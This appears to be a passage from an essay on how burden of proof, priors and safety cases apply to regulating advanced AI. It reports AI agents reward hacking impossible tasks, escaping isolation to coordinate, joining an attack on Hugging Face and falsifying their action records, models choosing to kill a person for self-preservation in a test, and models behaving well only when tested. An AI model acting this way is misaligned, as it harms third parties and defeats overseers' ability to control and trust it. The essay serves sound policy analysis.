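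Kaplow recognizes that priors are unavoidable. He says that ignoring them in decisions about future conduct would be like a doctor interpreting a test without asking how common the disease is. But with new technologies, people can often choose which past cases to base a prior on. Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, gives two examples for advanced AI. One person could count a hundred major inventions, none of which killed humanity, and conclude that the risk is about zero, while another could count the occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor and conclude that it is about 100 per cent. Contributors to the website LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

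Even so, arguing about priors is an improvement on saying "The burden of proof is on you", which can end a conversation. A person who states a prior has to give a reason for it and revise it as evidence arrives. The bakers might base theirs on all approved food additives, few of which proved harmful. The toxicologists might use the preservative's chemical family, several members of which damage the liver. Each side can then ask how similar those other substances are to the preservative. They also don't need to agree on a figure if both estimates are on the same side of the threshold, as 7 and 30 per cent would be.

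However, the formula doesn't replace every use of a burden of proof, because it assumes that someone has already produced the evidence. The company knows what is in its product and can test it more cheaply than its customers can, which is a reason to make the company pay for studies whatever the prior. The philosopher Aijaz and co-authors draw a related distinction between requiring more support for one belief than for another before adopting it and giving one side a greater duty to offer arguments. The first makes sense only when the belief serves a purpose besides truth, such as guiding action, while the second can be useful even to people who only want the truth. A threshold can represent the first, but who should find the evidence has to be decided separately.

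### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If the possible loss is large enough, the probability needed to justify a restriction becomes absurdly low. If the loss were $1,000 trillion instead of $1 trillion, a probability of 0.005 per cent would justify the $10 billion restriction. Someone could therefore justify almost any restriction, with almost no evidence, by describing a large enough catastrophe.

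The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007. In Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a much larger reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a chance Pascal gives him of keeping his word, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile on average.

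One reply is that larger promises should be harder to believe. If the probability falls at least as fast as the reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. Another reply is that an unsupported story usually has an equally unsupported opposite, like the fossil-fuel ban that ends in nuclear war. Unless evidence makes one story more likely than the other, neither gives a reason to act. These replies are good reasons to dismiss invented catastrophes, but not a danger with a known mechanism and a modest probability.

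A third reply is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. Most people live this way, but small risks add up, so a government would have to apply the limit to their total rather than to each decision separately.

The economist Martin Weitzman found a more technical version of the problem in 2009, while studying climate change. His *dismal theorem* assumes that limited data leave a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as the outcomes get worse. It also assumes that the harm to welfare grows without limit as people's consumption falls towards zero. Under these conditions the expected loss can be infinite, and society should apparently give up almost anything to reduce the risk.

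Whether the expected loss is finite depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger. Suppose that each time a disaster doubles in size, it becomes a quarter as likely. Each doubling then adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. If each doubling only halves the probability, every step adds the same amount and the total grows without limit.

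William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem depends on special assumptions about the tail and about how people value very low consumption. The total becomes finite if the possible loss has an upper limit, as it presumably does even for human extinction. But Weitzman's warning still applies, because the answer may then depend mostly on where the analyst sets that limit. A government can repeat the calculation with several limits. If the recommended policy changes each time, the precise-looking threshold is not a good reason to choose any of those policies.

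### When nobody has a good probability

The remaining objection is that under deep uncertainty there may be no probability to compare with the threshold. Some people treat this as a reason to go ahead. Alexander calls this mistake the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, "it'll be fine."

Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued on the blog *Marginal Revolution* that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. Cowen called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and concluded, "We should take the plunge." Alexander considers three ways to complete Cowen's argument. The first relies on a low historical rate of inventions destroying humanity, which brings back the problem of reference class tennis.

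The second is that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander imagines a huge alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might kill everyone. Listing a hundred possibilities doesn't make each of them 1 per cent likely, because some are more plausible than others and anyone can lengthen the list by dividing one possibility into several.

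The third is a rule that an unproved danger has a probability of zero. Alexander compares it to early assurances that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had yet done the studies, and there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Cowen could reply that he was defending a general policy of allowing innovation, which has served humanity well, rather than estimating the risk from AI. That is a better argument, but it relies on the past being a good guide to AI, and that assumption also needs support if the future is as unpredictable as Cowen thinks.

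Alexander makes the opposite mistake when he says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. A person who knows nothing about the preservative can't give 50 per cent to each of the possibilities that it is harmless, mildly harmful or seriously harmful, since only one can be true. With a threshold of 5 per cent, giving every unknown danger a 50 per cent chance would justify restricting almost everything, and giving it no chance would justify restricting nothing, but uncertainty alone supports neither policy.

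Officials can often make progress with a range of probabilities. Suppose they can only put the danger's probability between 2 and 20 per cent. The lighter rule described earlier is justified above about 1.7 per cent, so it is justified across the whole range. The stricter rule is worth its extra cost only above 10 per cent, so the range doesn't settle whether to adopt it. The government could impose the lighter rule now and pay for research that might show whether the probability is above 10 per cent. If experts can't defend even a range, the government will need a decision rule that works without probabilities, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, under the conditions Gardiner set out.

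## Whether forecasts and tests can show how dangerous advanced AI is

A government needs at least a rough probability of catastrophe to compare the danger of advanced AI with a threshold. Many people who work on AI safety offer an estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which they call p(doom). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI behave as intended, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Gold (2026) replied in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people would take this for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed AI cause an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Some critics go further and argue that nothing we could observe now would count against such a claim.

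### Three ways to justify a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for forecasts of human extinction from AI. Their view that governments may not restrict people based on these forecasts depends on this argument.

An *inductive* estimate is based on counts of similar past events. Insurers make such estimates for car accidents, and their figure for a driver might change by about a fifth if they used different past data. People have tried to do the same for AI by counting animal extinctions, economic upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

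A *deductive* estimate follows from a reliable model. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often a large one should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasters assume that a human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control it.

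That leaves *subjective* estimates, which express how confident the forecaster feels. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that the theory of subjective probability only requires a person's estimates to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives extinction 10 per cent must give survival 90 per cent, but 0.1 and 99.9 per cent would be just as consistent. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026).

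Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) spent months estimating various risks and trying to persuade one another. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
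|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

If a policy required a risk of at least 1 per cent, the experts' median estimate would justify it but the superforecasters' would not. Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the participants' written reasons ordinary speculation. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

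Individual estimates from late 2026 are no closer together. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who put the chance of AI disrupting normal life within a year at "maybe 20%". *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI does real harm, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he dismisses extinction by 2030 as a fantasy.

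These people are also not all forecasting the same thing. Shlegeris's figure covers wars and other collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, while Hubinger's covers only extinction within ten years. People soon lose track of such details. For example, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later gives his deadline as 2030.

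Alexander and Pinker may not need to agree on a number, though. Robbins notes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it.

### Whether a track record can help

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might cite a good record instead, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can have a good overall record and still routinely exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities range from 0 to 100 per cent. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that she never goes below 1 per cent, so she overstates every risk smaller than that.

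The two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Suppose we grade them with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. The second forecaster's habit worsens her score by less than a millionth of a point per event on average, whereas luck moves the score on a single event by about 0.3. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would have the better score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, we would need about a hundred million.

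This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Someone who looks only at the 1 per cent forecasts can detect the exaggeration much sooner. If the second forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 500 unrelated events and her figures are right, about five should happen, and the chance that none does is only 0.7 per cent. A habit of exaggerating rare risks can therefore be detected. The lack of similar cases is a more serious problem, because we wouldn't learn much about her judgement of superintelligent AI from 500 forecasts about floods and coups.

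Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and they then work among colleagues who share that belief. Scoring rules may push forecasts up further. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens, and later forecasts cannot make up for it, so it is safer to overestimate a small risk than to underestimate it. A forecaster who thinks one in a million and 2 per cent are equally likely to be the right probability gets the best expected score by reporting about 1 per cent.

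The selection effect is a good reason to be cautious about surveys of AI researchers. The point about scoring is weaker, because this forecaster should also use 1 per cent when comparing expected costs. If she is wrong, her mistake is giving equal weight to the estimates of 2 per cent and one in a million.

### Splitting the forecast into parts

Tokson thinks that experts have some evidence to go on, because each of the three parts of his estimate has precedents. For AI more capable than humans, he points to chess and standardized tests, where machines already beat most people. For AI with goals that conflict with ours, he cites a system trained to sort data quickly, which deleted the data because that was quickest. For the destruction of a less capable species, he notes that extinctions have run at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

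These precedents show that each part can happen, which can't be shown for many imagined disasters. But they don't show how often it does. If all we know is that each of the three parts has a probability between 10 and 90 per cent, the product lies between 0.1 and 73 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities is still useful, because two people who disagree about the total can find out which part they disagree about.

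Forecasters similarly argue that calling the risk "remote" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Once two people have stated probabilities, they can ask what would change their estimates. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and thinks AI systems will almost certainly never attack another company on their own initiative. A worried colleague puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and expects such an attack within a few years. If the attack comes, the sceptic has much more reason than her colleague to revise her estimate. Both can also make forecasts about the next year or two, so that others can see whose picture of AI is more accurate.

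Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress but object to vague questions. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the figure, but only because the question defines parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would prefer forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or military spending.

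A reader of their essay pointed out that a forecast of disaster may already assume people will act to prevent it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it, which makes extinction by asteroid less likely. That lower probability doesn't mean nobody needs to prepare to deflect asteroids. In the same way, someone may give AI a p(doom) of 1 per cent because she expects governments to regulate it well. To choose a policy, a government needs a *conditional* forecast, which estimates one event on the assumption that another occurs, so that it can tell how much the danger would change if it acted. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to find out how far this skill extends to other questions, including conditional ones.

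### Who was right about AI progress

By late 2026, people could check many of the shorter-term forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders were the only group that had, on the whole, overestimated it slightly.

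Some forecasts greatly underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and the best AI reached 94 per cent by September. Other forecasts were closer. In a survey that the research organization Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 per cent, almost exactly the actual result, although the respondents underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

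This record weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that, if we must trust anyone's extinction estimates, we should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts' because trained forecasters usually outperform specialists. The specialists did better at forecasting AI progress. Anyone whose low p(doom) depended on slow progress should now raise it. For example, someone who gave 50 per cent to AI surpassing humans and 30 per cent to each of Tokson's other two parts would have a combined probability of 4.5 per cent. Raising the first figure to 90 per cent would bring that to 8.1 per cent.

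But the other two figures don't change, because a mathematics test doesn't reveal what an AI system will do with its abilities. In Todd's scoring, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, even though they had badly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Forecasting AI's abilities seems to be a separate skill from forecasting its effects on the world, including a catastrophe.

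The same caution applies to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. This accuracy about the overall pace makes the first half of the scenario more credible, even though it greatly underestimated the largest AI company's revenue. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. That ending also depends on the AI's goals, and no one has yet scored a forecast about those.

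### What people can test now

Researchers can already measure what an AI system can do, whether it deceives the people testing it, and whether it goes beyond its instructions, but they can't run an experiment to see whether an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity would do so.

Many tests of AI behaviour use invented scenarios. In one that Anthropic constructed, several AI models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. The result shows that the models can produce such a plan, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do in a real situation. A model may detect that it is being tested, and the researchers designed the scenario to encourage that choice.

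Part of this objection does not apply to an incident that nobody planned. In July 2026 OpenAI gave a set of hacking exercises to tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

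The trouble began with a flaw in the exercises. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent could not be solved in the required way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the program they expected to grade them. Greenblatt's own summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says they had a method of cheating that worked on every task within four hours. But they expected the grader to check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never installed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked.

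The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because the attack might help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help one another. Some also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. METR found such falsification in about 7 per cent of the records, always as a small trial. In the cases it examined, the agents meant to deceive the grader, not a human.

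The break-in is good evidence that current AI systems can knowingly exceed their instructions, work together to do so and try to hide what they have done, but it does not show that they would kill anyone. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, or how their training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and had already documented dozens of others across the major companies. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

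How much the break-in should change anyone's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how likely such an incident was without that danger. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 10 per cent and thinks that, if the danger is real, an incident like this had an 80 per cent chance of happening by now. If she thinks it was just as likely without the danger, because badly designed tests produce cheating anyway, her estimate stays at 10 per cent. If she thinks it had a 40 per cent chance without the danger, her estimate rises to 18 per cent, and if she thinks it had a 10 per cent chance, her estimate rises to 47 per cent. It is easy to claim afterwards that one expected the incident, so forecasts made before July 2026 are worth more than later explanations.

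### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

One such document is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which appeared eight months before the break-in. All three authors work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods produce AI with alien preferences, and that such AI will kill everyone as a side effect once it is powerful enough.

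Barnett and colleagues ask what the thesis implies about the weaker systems that already exist, rather than asking for an example of a murderous superintelligence. They argue that if the thesis implies nothing about existing systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that no evidence available in practice could count against it.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence about existing systems. They list cases in which AI models blackmailed people, cheated on programming tasks, praised Hitler or encouraged users' delusions, and they say that alien drives would look like this. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are human, and that they are rare.

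That reply has two weaknesses. First, humans have done almost every bad thing imaginable, so the theory that AI has human drives is about as hard to refute as the theory that it has alien ones. Second, human drives are not reassuring. S.K., a LessWrong contributor, writes that if AI has them, making it safe could be as hard as preventing the Germans from embracing Nazism.

Whether bad behaviour is rare depends on what one counts. In July 2026 only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board, but of the 533 that had been using it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. We can learn little about how AI systems behave under unusual pressure from an average over millions of ordinary conversations. However, Barnett and colleagues had named cheating on tests, which researchers call "reward hacking", as one of the more plausible risks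 from AI. The break-in grew out of such cheating, so it also fits their view fairly well.

Barnett and colleagues' most persuasive argument is that people will be able to learn from mistakes with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will have only one try, because an AI is either too weak to kill us or strong enough to succeed. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI systems will pass through a long stage in between, like Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but can't take over the world. They say the systems' faults will come to light while people can still correct them, as OpenAI did when it made each version of GPT more obedient than the last.

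The break-in partly supports this, because the agents were in the middle range, people noticed what they had done, and OpenAI shut down the main model involved. But OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. Correction only works if people find the fault in time and understand its cause. Barnett and colleagues are also predicting that methods that work on systems in the middle range will keep working beyond it. Neither they nor Yudkowsky and Soares can test their predictions yet.

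Both camps have made predictions that failed. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee that AI as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures. For example, GPT-3 didn't know how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two, but GPT-4 did. Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". This is a reason to give less weight to Marcus's judgement of how capable AI will become, but it doesn't refute his view that AI won't kill everyone by 2030.

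A forecast with a date can in principle be tested, but a single result may be only weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks Shlegeris's estimate of 20 per cent for the coming year and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1 per cent are equally likely to be right. If the year passes without the event, her confidence in Shlegeris's estimate should fall only from 50 to 44 per cent, because he also thought the event would probably not happen that year.

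### What the absence of catastrophe shows

Barnett and colleagues also argue that millions of people use AI every day, yet hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill us. They compare AI to a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague might be trying to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence. S.K. replies that no existing AI could survive without people or take over from them, so it would gain nothing by trying to kill us.

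The clean test result for the bread preservative raised the same problem. How reassuring it was depended on whether the test would have detected the harm. Suppose that someone starts with a 10 per cent probability that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous, and let *d* be the chance that a real danger would have caused serious harm by now. If AI is safe, there will certainly have been no such harm. The probability of danger, given that nothing serious has happened, is then

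0.1 × (1 − *d*) / [0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9]

| Chance that a real danger would have shown by now (*d*) | Probability of danger after no serious harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

S.K. is near the top of the table. If AI becomes dangerous only once it can defeat humanity, years of peaceful chatbots are almost no evidence of safety. Barnett and colleagues are nearer the bottom because they think murderous preferences would have appeared in weaker systems. The colleague's cookies are reassuring because a poisoner could already have acted, and because we know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. We have no such experience of superintelligent AI.

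The right value of *d* also depends on the danger in question. A few years of capable models without serious harm are fairly good evidence against the fear that criminals will use chatbots to make poisons, but poor evidence against the fear of an AI that waits until it can win, as in *AI 2027*. *d* should also rise as systems become more capable. If several generations of much more powerful AI do no serious harm, someone who still gives the same estimate ought to explain why none of them would have revealed the danger.

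### The evidence dilemma

Narayanan and Kapoor admit at the start of their essay that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late". The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected against a danger that grows quickly.

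The dilemma is less severe if warning signs appear before a danger becomes unmanageable. In the earlier example of the $10 billion restriction, waiting was cheaper only if the chance of a timely warning was above 39 per cent. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence about both that chance and the danger itself. Today's AI systems do give warnings. Outside investigators could reconstruct most of what the agents had done in the break-in, largely because the agents recorded their reasoning and made little effort to disguise it. More capable systems might hide their actions better, in which case the chance of a timely warning would fall as the danger grew.

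Governments and companies can get some of the missing evidence without waiting for a disaster. They could have independent researchers examine what METR's agreement left out, above all whether agents that will attack another company to pass a test would also do something much worse. Sceptics and worried researchers could each state their predictions beforehand. If agents under similar pressure reliably refused to hurt people, those who expect a catastrophe should lower their estimates of the risk. If the agents went ahead, Barnett and colleagues would have to explain why further rounds of testing and correction will be enough.

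## Whether developers can show that an advanced AI system is safe

Independent researchers can examine an AI company's models and records only as far as the company lets them, as METR found during its six days at OpenAI. Several proposals would therefore require the company to show that a model is safe before building or releasing it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) uses that term for a developer's case, made in advance, that its activities keep risks below acceptable limits. A regulator would decide which risks count and how low they must be. The developer would have to supply the evidence and could not go ahead without it.

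### Why the developer might carry the burden

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a detailed version of this system, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs. A company that wants to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power first needs a permit. To get one, the company describes the model, its security measures and the abilities it expects the model to acquire. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the company plans an experiment to test each one. The company may release the model only after the experiments succeed. The process starts before training because a company could use a dangerous model internally without releasing it, and thieves could steal it.

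Miotti (2025) argues in *Taking control* that AI companies' own safety policies put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Under these policies, development continues until auditors find that a model already has dangerous abilities. In nuclear power and other high-risk industries, the company has to show beforehand that its plans are safe.

Developers know how they trained the model and what went wrong along the way, which is one reason to put the burden of proof on them. An approval system would make them hand over that evidence to get a permit. But a disclosure law could also give the public access to it, as the law in *Schaffer v. Weast* gave parents access to school records. Developers' knowledge is therefore a reason to make them produce evidence, but it doesn't show that they should lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

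A better argument for that stronger rule is that the company collects most of the profit from a risky model, while a catastrophe would hurt everyone. *Certified Safe* adds that competition tempts companies to skimp on safety. Deciding doubtful cases against the company gives it a reason to pay for tests that would settle them, whereas deciding them in its favour rewards it for leaving them doubtful. But other people also benefit from a good model, so a company that must pay for all the testing may give up on a model that would have been worth having.

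The developer can also often reduce the risk most cheaply. It can change the system's training or delay its release, whereas thousands of hospitals and power companies would each have to strengthen their own defences. But the cheapest measure depends on the risk. Screening orders for dangerous biological materials, for example, may cost less than making every chatbot refuse to discuss them.

### How a safety case works

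A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapt the method to AI from six British industries that already use it. The company first says what it wants to release, in what setting and for how long. It then breaks down the claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe into specific outcomes it has to rule out, such as someone stealing the model or using it to build a weapon. For each outcome, it examines the parts of the system one at a time and then how they could interact.

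Suppose a company claims that its new model can't break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Clymer and colleagues call this an *inability* argument. The table breaks a simplified version of it into sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The testers know the main ways a model could carry out the attack | A list from experienced hackers | Someone thinks of another way |
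| A model that could carry out the attack could also do certain practice tasks | A comparison with real break-ins | A real attack needs less skill than the tasks |
| The model can't do the practice tasks | Test results | The testers made too few attempts |
| The model isn't hiding an ability or merely short of practice | It still fails after extra training on human examples | The extra training doesn't bring out the ability |
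| The model won't gain the ability after release | Limits on changing the model, and repeated tests | Users find a way around the limits |

The argument can be no stronger than its weakest sub-claim. Clymer and colleagues think the first sub-claim may be hard to justify, because testers are unlikely to consider every strategy. For example, users may connect the model to other software that makes it much more capable. Suppose the first sub-claim is 70 per cent likely to be true, each of the other four is 99 per cent likely, and all five are independent. The chance that all five are true is then about 67 per cent. Making the other four certain would raise it only to 70 per cent, so the company should spend its money on finding more attack strategies.

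If one of the sub-claims turns out to be false, the model may still be harmless. But the company has failed to support its overall claim, and under affirmative safety that is enough to stop the release.

An inability argument stops working once the model acquires the ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the company's Astra model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can no longer argue that such a model is too weak to do harm by hacking. It has to use one of the other kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues describe:

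- A *control* argument holds that safeguards such as monitoring and restricted internet access would stop the model from causing a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in shows how this can fail, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working in isolation.
- A *trustworthiness* argument holds that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend. The company has to rule out the possibility that the model is behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave.
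- A *deference* argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems, which the company must first show to be trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues expect companies to move down this list as their systems become more powerful. They rated particular arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful AI, and gave none of them full marks on all three.

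They also recommend that someone prepare a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the company's safety case. This addresses the problem that, when developers bear the burden of proof, the party with the most to gain from approval also chooses the tests and writes up the results.

### Whether demanding proof amounts to a ban

Critics object that nobody can prove an advanced AI model safe, so a law that demands proof amounts to a ban. Drug makers can meet a similar demand because regulators know what a successful trial looks like. For AI, there is no agreed test and no example of a very powerful model that everyone knows to be safe. Officials would therefore have to refuse every application or accept something less than proof. If they accepted thousands of pages of documents, only companies with large legal departments could apply. If they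 accepted proof of something narrow, such as that a chatbot never uses insulting language, they would still know little about the risk of a catastrophe.

This objection succeeds if "proof" means certainty, but regulators of other dangerous technologies don't require that. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which wants designers to show that a reactor's core will suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years on average. It also wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that Americans face. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, calls a failure "incredible" if its chance is below one in ten million a year. These limits allow for some accidents, and companies still build reactors and electrical equipment.

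Aviation also shows that a large industry can operate under strict approval rules. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But approving aircraft designs can't prevent every kind of accident. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

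Wasil and colleagues suggest similar limits for AI, such as a one in 100,000 chance of AI escaping human control and a one in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock, though they offer these figures only as illustrations. A regulator would still have to decide whether a limit applies to each company, each year or each model. If it applies to each model, the total risk would still add up across releases. A fixed limit also leaves out what people lose if a useful model stays off the market, so a regulator setting one would have to weigh that loss against the harm from approving a dangerous model.

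The objection still has force because developers may be unable to show that they have met a stated limit. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged. If there is no comparable way to estimate the chance of an AI escaping human control, a limit of one in 100,000 would block every model that might be capable of escaping, just as a demand for certainty would. It would still allow models that are plainly too weak to escape. The requirement therefore becomes more like a ban as models improve.

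Some supporters, such as Miotti, would still ban training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, roughly the amount he attributes to ChatGPT, except at a single international laboratory. Today's leading models are far above that limit. His plan would use safety cases only for models below it. He also criticizes companies' current tests, arguing that nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable ways to test for them. His own plan has the same problem, because a company would need that list and those tests to show that a smaller model is safe.

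### What testing can establish

The most direct way to show that a system rarely fails is to try it many times. Suppose a model has probability *p* of doing something dangerous on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians often look for the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

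(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

So after *n* trials without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

If the model fails once, showing that its failure rate is below one in a million takes about 4.7 million trials, rather than the 3 million needed if it never fails. A model whose failure rate is exactly one in a million still has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. If companies submitted twenty such models, we should expect about one to pass by luck.

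A company can run three million short conversations automatically, but it is much harder to run three million tasks that each take an AI agent a day. At $100 of computing per task, the tests would cost $300 million, and a substantially changed model would need new ones. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At that rate, a model that handles a billion conversations a day could do something dangerous in a thousand of them.

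The 3/*n* rule also works only if the trials resemble real use, and they might not. Users may ask for things that no tester thought of. Clymer and colleagues worry about inputs that make a model misbehave badly and are too rare to turn up in testing, but common enough to occur once millions of people use it. Attackers also choose their inputs. A request that gets around a model's safeguards might come up once in a billion random conversations, but after someone publishes it, anyone can use it whenever they want.

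The model may also detect that it is being tested. If it behaves well only for that reason, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves elsewhere. Tests of a car's brakes don't have this problem, because brakes can't detect a test.

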